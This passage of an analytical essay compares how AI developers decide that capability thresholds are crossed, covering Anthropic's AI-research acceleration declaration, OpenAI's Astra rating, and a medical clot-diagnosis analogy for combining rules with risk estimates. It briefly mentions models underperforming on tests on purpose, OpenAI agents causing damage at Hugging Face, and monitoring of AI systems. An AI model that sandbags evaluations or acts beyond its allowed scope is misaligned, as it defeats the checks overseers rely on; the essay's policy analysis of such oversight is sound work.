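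The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny. In Anthropic's example of ninefold growth in a normal year, a factor of 2 means 81-fold growth and a factor of 1.97 means

$$9^{1.97} \approx 76$$

Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 76-fold from 81-fold growth. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) summarises METR's estimate that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In Anthropic's example, that range means anywhere from 17-fold to 729-fold growth a year. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

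The estimate is centred on the threshold, and its range is too wide to show which side the company is on, so defining the trigger with a precise number doesn't make the decision precise. METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy, which compares progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.

Outsiders have even less evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and list what it had to leave out, so readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing.

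### Anthropic declares the threshold met

Anthropic made the declaration in documents for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires a company to describe the risks to its business. Zinner traces how the wording changed over two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company added that this had happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold.

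Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's research staff. The decision is compatible with that assessment because the policy allows the company to count a doubling of progress that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

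A good reason to count expected progress is that by the time test scores show that progress has doubled, the company has already done the research that produced it. If the July models were past the threshold, Anthropic declared it met 118 days late. At the threshold pace, effective computing power would have grown about fourfold in that time. A trigger that required firm measurements would probably come even later.

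But an expectation is much harder to check than a score. Anthropic has not revealed which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when, and METR couldn't publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models. A company could also put off a declaration by expecting less acceleration. Anthropic could reduce this problem by giving METR sealed forecasts to publish a year later with the results.

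The risk of legal liability may also have encouraged Anthropic to be candid. Its clearest statement about the threshold appeared in a share offering document, and American law can make a company liable to investors if it leaves an important risk out of a share offering. No comparable penalty applies to an overoptimistic Risk Report. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. However, nobody outside the company can tell how much liability mattered, and Anthropic also had new information by November.

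Anthropic has not announced a pause in response to meeting the threshold. In addition to the logs and security research it had already planned for this stage, it intends to use AI to look for security threats from staff and AI systems. It also wants its own testers to become better at getting around its safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. It told investors that it was still working out what meeting the threshold implied.

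No particular model has crossed the threshold, which is part of the difficulty. Under Anthropic's policy, some duties depend on whether a report covers a model past the threshold, and others on whether the company has such a model or soon will. A declaration about future models doesn't make clear which duties apply now.

### The three decisions compared

| | Claude Opus 4 | Astra | AI research at Anthropic |
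|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help with biological and similar weapons | Critical hacking ability | Progress at twice the normal pace because of AI |
| Main evidence | A trial just short of its cutoff | Benchmarks and expert-led attacks on real software | An estimated pace close to double, and unpublished forecasts |
| Who decided | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What was decisive | Staff couldn't rule danger out | Staff couldn't rule danger out, then judged it confirmed | Staff expected faster progress |
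| What followed | Classifiers and tighter security | Slower development, more monitoring, limited access | Plans for monitoring, security research and reports |
| Time taken | About three months of preparation, no delay to release | 25 days from suspicion to confirmation | 88 days from the report of "not met" to "met" |
| Outside evidence | A later laboratory trial was inconclusive | The AI Security Institute's test supports the rating | METR found an earlier crossing plausible |

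Test scores mattered in all three cases, mainly because they removed reasons to think the model was safe. For Opus 4 and Astra, the safeguards began when staff could no longer argue that it was. In the two decisions with a preset threshold, the result fell just below it (2.53 against 2.8 and 1.97 against 2), so a strict counting rule would not have triggered safeguards. Anthropic acted at once on the first result, when the safeguards were ready and affordable, and took longer over the second.

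Crossing a capability threshold does not necessarily mean that the risk is high. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the AI research threshold but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for hacking ability and released it two days later because it believed the safeguards would prevent severe harm. Risk depends on a model's safeguards, who has access to it and how it behaves, as well as what it can do. But "low" was a verbal rating in each of Anthropic's reports, and neither company published a probability that anyone could later compare with events.

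Three cases are too few to show how often such triggers go wrong. Even if all three alarms were correct, the true share of correct alarms could be as low as 37%, because at that rate three alarms would all be correct about 5% of the time ($0.37^3 \approx 0.05$). Nobody yet knows whether Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need its safeguards. The sensitivity of the triggers is even harder to judge, because the table includes only cases in which a developer raised the alarm and would omit a dangerous model that passed its tests without arousing suspicion.

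## Can a rule and a risk model share one trigger?

Yes, and emergency doctors have used this kind of combination for about 20 years to decide who needs a scan for a blood clot in the lung. A points score gives the starting risk, a blood test updates it, and patients avoid the scan only if both suggest a low risk. AI developers could combine a counting rule and a risk estimate in at least four ways, which differ mainly in what happens when the evidence is unclear or the two conflict.

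### A score, a blood test and a scan

A clot in the lung can kill, but its symptoms, such as breathlessness and chest pain, often have other causes. A CT scan finds most clots but exposes the patient to radiation. Doctors therefore start with the Wells score, which gives 1 to 3 points for each of seven findings, such as a fast heart rate or recent surgery. If the total is 4 or less, they measure D-dimer, a substance that forms when clots break down, and skip the scan if the level is at most 500 micrograms per litre. All other patients get a scan.

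In the Christopher study, which van Belle and colleagues published in 2006, Dutch hospitals used this sequence on 3,306 patients. About a third (1,057) had a low score and a normal D-dimer level. Of the 1,028 who then took no blood-thinning drugs, five (0.5%) had a clot within three months, and the true rate is probably between 0.2% and 1.1%. The rate was 1.3% among untreated patients whose scans had shown no clot, so the patients who skipped the scan did at least as well as those with a clear one.

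*Excluding pulmonary embolism in primary care using the Wells-rule* reports that its D-dimer tests had a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 56.9%, which gives a normal result a likelihood ratio of about 0.04. *Evaluation of the modified Wells score in predicting venous thromboembolic disease* cites research in which 5% to 8% of patients with a low score had a clot, compared with about 40% of those with a high score. A normal D-dimer result lowers a risk of 8% to 0.3%, but a risk of 40% only to 2.5%. This is why doctors rely on the blood test only when the score is low. The test also has to be sensitive enough. A normal result from a two-minute bedside version that catches 85% of clots would lower a risk of 8% only to 1.7%.

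Researchers have since relaxed the D-dimer limit for some patients. Levels rise with age, so for patients over 50 doctors can set the limit at 10 times the patient's age, or 750 for a 75-year-old. Healio's *Diagnostic strategy for pulmonary embolism could reduce use of CT* (2019) describes a study in which patients with a low clinical probability and a level below 1,000, twice the old limit, were at low risk during follow-up. For patients at very low risk, an eight-item checklist called PERC can replace the blood test as well.

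The sequence still depends on judgement. One of the most heavily weighted items in the Wells score is whether the doctor thinks a clot is the most likely diagnosis, according to the review *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*. Many doctors also ignored the sequence. NEJM Clinician reports that they kept scanning virtually every patient with a suspected clot, despite evidence that some didn't need a scan.

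When the score or the blood test is worrying, the scan settles the diagnosis for most patients. AI developers have no equivalent of the scan, so they need to decide in advance what to do with a model whose risk remains uncertain.

### Using a risk limit to set the rule

One option, which Koessler and colleagues recommend, is to use the risk estimate only once, to decide where the rule's line should be. They note that few industries use risk thresholds indirectly like this, but that American nuclear regulators do so to work out which safety measures are adequate.

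Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of a man-made epidemic. Analysts think that someone makes a serious attempt to start one every five years (0.2 attempts a year), and that an attempt has a 1% chance of success without AI. The highest acceptable chance of success with AI is then

$$s = 1\% + \frac{0.1\%}{0.2} = 1.5\%$$

A model reaches the capability threshold if it would raise an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. The developer then looks for test results that indicate this much help, instead of re-estimating the risk of an epidemic for every new model.

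However, errors in the estimate carry over into the rule. The highest acceptable chance of success is 1.1% if someone makes an attempt every year, but 3% if attempts come only once in 20 years. The strictest of these limits would be almost impossible to test. Even the Active Site trial would probably not have detected a doubling of the odds of success. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not be the only basis for them.

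OpenAI already does something similar in its Preparedness Framework, which uses a "holistic risk assessment" to define capability levels. But the levels come without a risk limit or a calculation, so outsiders can't work out how they would change if attacks turned out to be twice as common.

### Provisional safeguards

A developer could instead use a sensitive checklist to apply safeguards immediately, then use a fuller risk analysis to decide whether to keep, strengthen or lift them. OpenAI did roughly this in August 2026, while Astra's hacking ability was still in doubt.

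*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) proposes a more detailed procedure for AI that speeds up AI research. A company might test a model on ten research tasks and pause development if it can do five of them unaided. If staff doubt that the model is dangerous, the company gives a few employees access and runs a randomised trial to measure how much it helps them. If the company decides to continue development, it reviews the decision every month for six months and sets a new test that would trigger another pause.

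The danger is that the fuller analysis may lift safeguards from dangerous models. The checklist from the earlier example, which fires on test E or any two of the four weak tests, catches 98.9% of dangerous models and flags 53.4% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, it would put provisional safeguards on 99 dangerous models and 481 harmless ones. Suppose the fuller analysis then clears 80% of the flagged harmless models and 10% of the flagged dangerous ones. It would lift the safeguards on 385 harmless models but also on 10 dangerous ones, leaving safeguards on only 89 of the 100 dangerous models.

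The final sensitivity is therefore 89%, however cautious the checklist was. It stays at 98% only if the analysis wrongly clears no more than about 1% of dangerous models, and nobody can yet show that an analysis of AI risk is that reliable. The developer can reduce the problem by requiring new evidence, such as a laboratory trial, before it lifts any safeguards, because reinterpreting the same test results mostly gives staff a second chance to reach the answer they wanted.

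### Two triggers, either of which is enough

A third approach lets either the rule or the risk estimate trigger safeguards, but the developer can lift them only if both are below their thresholds. The lung clot sequence works much like this, since patients avoid a scan only if both their score and their D-dimer level are low.

Suppose the rule catches 90% of dangerous models and the risk estimate catches 80%. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is

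$$(1 - 0.9) \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.02$$

or 2%. If the estimate catches nothing that the rule misses, the two together still miss 10%, the same as the rule alone.

Combining the two can also increase false alarms. If the rule flags 15% of harmless models and the estimate flags 10%, together they flag 23.5% if their false alarms are independent ($1 - 0.85 \times 0.9$). The total would be 15% if the rule already flagged every harmless model that the estimate did, and 25% if they never flagged the same one. The table assumes independent false alarms and 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous. The rule alone gives 135 false alarms, and adding the estimate raises that to about 212.

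| Share of the rule's misses that the estimate catches | Dangerous models missed | Extra false alarms for each extra dangerous model caught |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (independent errors) | 2 | 10 |
| 40% | 6 | 19 |
| 10% | 9 | 77 |
| 0% | 10 | No extra dangerous models caught |

If the rule and the risk estimate make independent errors, adding the estimate is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a miss is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the estimate catches only a tenth of the rule's misses, a miss has to be 77 times as bad. Both figures assume that one AI model in ten is dangerous. If only one in 100 were, a miss would have to be about 105 times as bad with independent errors.

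For AI, the errors are likely to overlap, because analysts often base risk estimates on the same test scores that the rule uses. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's abilities, or the model underperforms on purpose, the rule's count and the risk estimate will both be too low. A developer can reduce the overlap by using different evidence for each. For instance, the rule could use quick tests, while the estimate draws on human trials and records of real attacks.

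Davidson's two warning signs for faster AI research use different evidence in this way. Either is enough for a pause unless strong protections are in place. The first sign is that a company's software has made three years of progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. The second is that a model can do many AI research tasks unaided. Davidson wants to prevent progress at three times its 2020–23 pace. If the pace jumped straight from normal to triple, the first sign would appear only after nine months, since nine months at the normal pace and nine at triple add up to 36 months of normal progress. The second sign is meant to catch such a jump.

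Requiring a model to pass both triggers helps only if the developer can't keep retesting it. If the triggers' errors are independent, a dangerous model has a 2% chance of passing both in one round of testing. If the developer could run ten independent rounds and use the best result, the chance would rise to 18%. The decision should therefore take every round into account.

### Safeguards that rise in steps

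A developer can also set a separate action threshold for each safeguard, so that different levels of estimated risk trigger different safeguards. This table gives an example with invented figures.

| Safeguard | Harm if the model is harmless | Extra benefit if it is dangerous | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Filters on dangerous requests | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Access for vetted users only | 30 | 70 | 30% |
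| No release | 60 | 40 | 60% |

If the developer had to apply all four or none, the combined threshold would be 24% (96 divided by 400). A model with an estimated risk of 23% would get no protection, while one at 25% would not be released. With separate steps, both models get monitoring and filters.

Steps also make rough estimates more useful. If analysts can say only that the risk is between 2% and 20%, monitoring is clearly justified and vetted access clearly isn't. Only filters are in doubt, and the developer can treat that doubt as a reason to apply them. With a single threshold at 10%, the same estimate wouldn't settle whether to apply safeguards at all.

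Staff also have less reason to push an estimate below a threshold when only one safeguard depends on it. But the German birth weight payments had eight cutoffs, and hospitals gamed them because each one was still worth thousands of euros. A developer would have a similar motive at any threshold that delayed a release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards that differ by stage. Models in research run in isolated environments, models that staff use get alignment tests and close monitoring, and models for the public get protection against misuse. The safeguards depend on how many people can reach a model rather than on an estimated probability of harm. This makes them easy to apply, but a dangerous model can do serious damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

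### Who does what

The table shows one way to divide the work under each approach. In all four approaches, someone outside the company takes part in the step where the company would gain most from an answer that suits it.

| Approach | Who supplies the inputs | Who decides | While evidence is unclear | How the line changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit sets the rule | Outside analysts estimate the risk, and the developer tests the model | A regulator sets the limit, and the developer applies the rule | Treat the model as over the line | Put new data into the published calculation |
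| Provisional safeguards | The developer runs the checklist, and outside testers help with the analysis | The developer applies safeguards, and an outside reviewer must agree to lift them | Keep the provisional safeguards | Review it on a date set when the safeguards begin |
| Either trigger is enough | A team at the company and an outside team use separate evidence | Neither team can overrule the other's alarm | Keep the safeguards until both teams clear the model | Change one trigger at a time and report both results |
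| Safeguards in steps | The developer estimates a range, and outsiders check it | The developer applies every step the range justifies | Use the upper end of the range | Adjust one step when its cost or effectiveness changes |

Using the upper end of a range is cautious only if the range reflects the full uncertainty. A team under pressure can make it too narrow, which is one reason to have outsiders check the work.

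### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI combined fixed rules with judgement in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before staff continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

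The journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines"). After the training team makes its case, another member of staff looks for flaws, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

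Fixed rules still apply during the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. Staff also need a plan for pausing every affected run if they discover something that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw. The guidelines therefore let people use judgement to decide whether to start a run, but a simple rule can stop it. This makes sense because an automatic pause doesn't require anyone to admit that the case was wrong.

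The individual vetoes work like several triggers, any one of which is enough. If three leaders each had a 60% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and their errors were independent, all three would miss it 6.4% of the time. But they read the same documents and work for the same company, so their errors probably overlap a good deal.

The dissenting report also depends on staff who feel free to disagree. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang (who had helped lead the company's work on safety cases) and Balesni write that their dismissal from OpenAI left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute. An outside reviewer would be less exposed to that pressure.

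*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI on 16 November, names four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will independently assess the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Such assessors would have the most influence over a trigger if OpenAI needed their agreement to lift safeguards. Davidson goes further and wants any decision to improve AI capabilities rapidly to require an outside organisation's approval.

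### Moving a line for good reasons

A threshold that never changes can become a bad one. The old D-dimer limit led to needless scans for many older patients, and raising it was an improvement even though it loosened the rule. Doctors could be confident of that because researchers had followed patients whose results fell below the higher limit to see whether they developed clots. AI developers can't run that kind of test for catastrophes, so they have to rely more on the procedure for changing the threshold.

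Existing procedures for updating frameworks are thin. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) lists the lack of clear mechanisms for regular updates among the criticisms of developers' frameworks. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework undergoes a formal assessment at least once a year. Those who can propose changes include the head of safety systems and the company's top lawyer. An annual review helps keep the framework current, but both work for the company that would bear the cost of a stricter threshold.

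A developer could register its thresholds with an outside body before testing. The registration would include the list of tests, the cutoffs, the tools and time for elicitation, the number of attempts, and the safeguards that would follow. The outside body would then see any change the developer made after getting a result, which would make convenient changes easier to spot.

Registration shouldn't prevent developers from correcting a bad test. OpenAI had good reason to rebuild ExploitBench after Astra's suspicious perfect score. In a case like that, the developer could publish both results and explain which one it used.

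Tightening a line should also be easier than loosening it. A developer could tighten a line immediately but loosen one only with outside approval, and only for models it hasn't yet tested. Unnecessary safeguards could then pile up, so the outside body would have to decide by a deadline and approve changes that the evidence supports.

Pistillo proposes moving part of the decision out of companies by having standards bodies define "precursory capabilities", the early components of dangerous abilities, in a list that every developer would use. Each company's safety cases and framework would then inform each other, so that a weak safety case could lead to stronger safeguards or a revised threshold. This feedback matters because a safety case applies only to particular circumstances. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system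 is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". A developer that gives an old model new tools has changed the context and should review the argument.

### Cost, delay and complexity

All of this takes time and money. OpenAI said its stronger security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer that applies provisional safeguards to 481 harmless models to protect against 99 dangerous ones also burdens many users who never posed a threat. These burdens are easier to accept if the safeguard is a filter than a pause.

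Delay can also make a careful analysis useless. The Active Site results came out about six months after the trial ended, and developers had released better models by then. Provisional safeguards would at least have protected the public in the meantime, while a policy of waiting for proof would have left the models without safeguards.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) makes a more basic objection to using safety cases to decide how fast AI develops. Nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that a model capable of causing catastrophe is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements and might favour some companies over others. Westover expects that commercial pressure would then lead reviewers to approve dangerous models. Safety cases could also stop development too late, after thieves could have stolen the methods, or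 hold it back for too long.

The objection about judgement applies most strongly to provisional safeguards, because a persuasive but wrong analysis can lead to their removal. The objection is weaker if a simple rule can keep safeguards in place on its own, though the rule would still miss dangers that its tests don't cover. None of the four approaches fully solves the timing problem, because a company may have weak security long before any model reaches a threshold.

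As a stopgap, Westover suggests rules that don't require anyone to assess a model, such as a ban on using AI models less than six months old for AI research. An inspector could check compliance from dates and usage records, and a developer couldn't avoid the rule by doing badly on a test. But the rule would delay harmless models as long as dangerous ones, and a model that was dangerous at first might be just as dangerous six months later.
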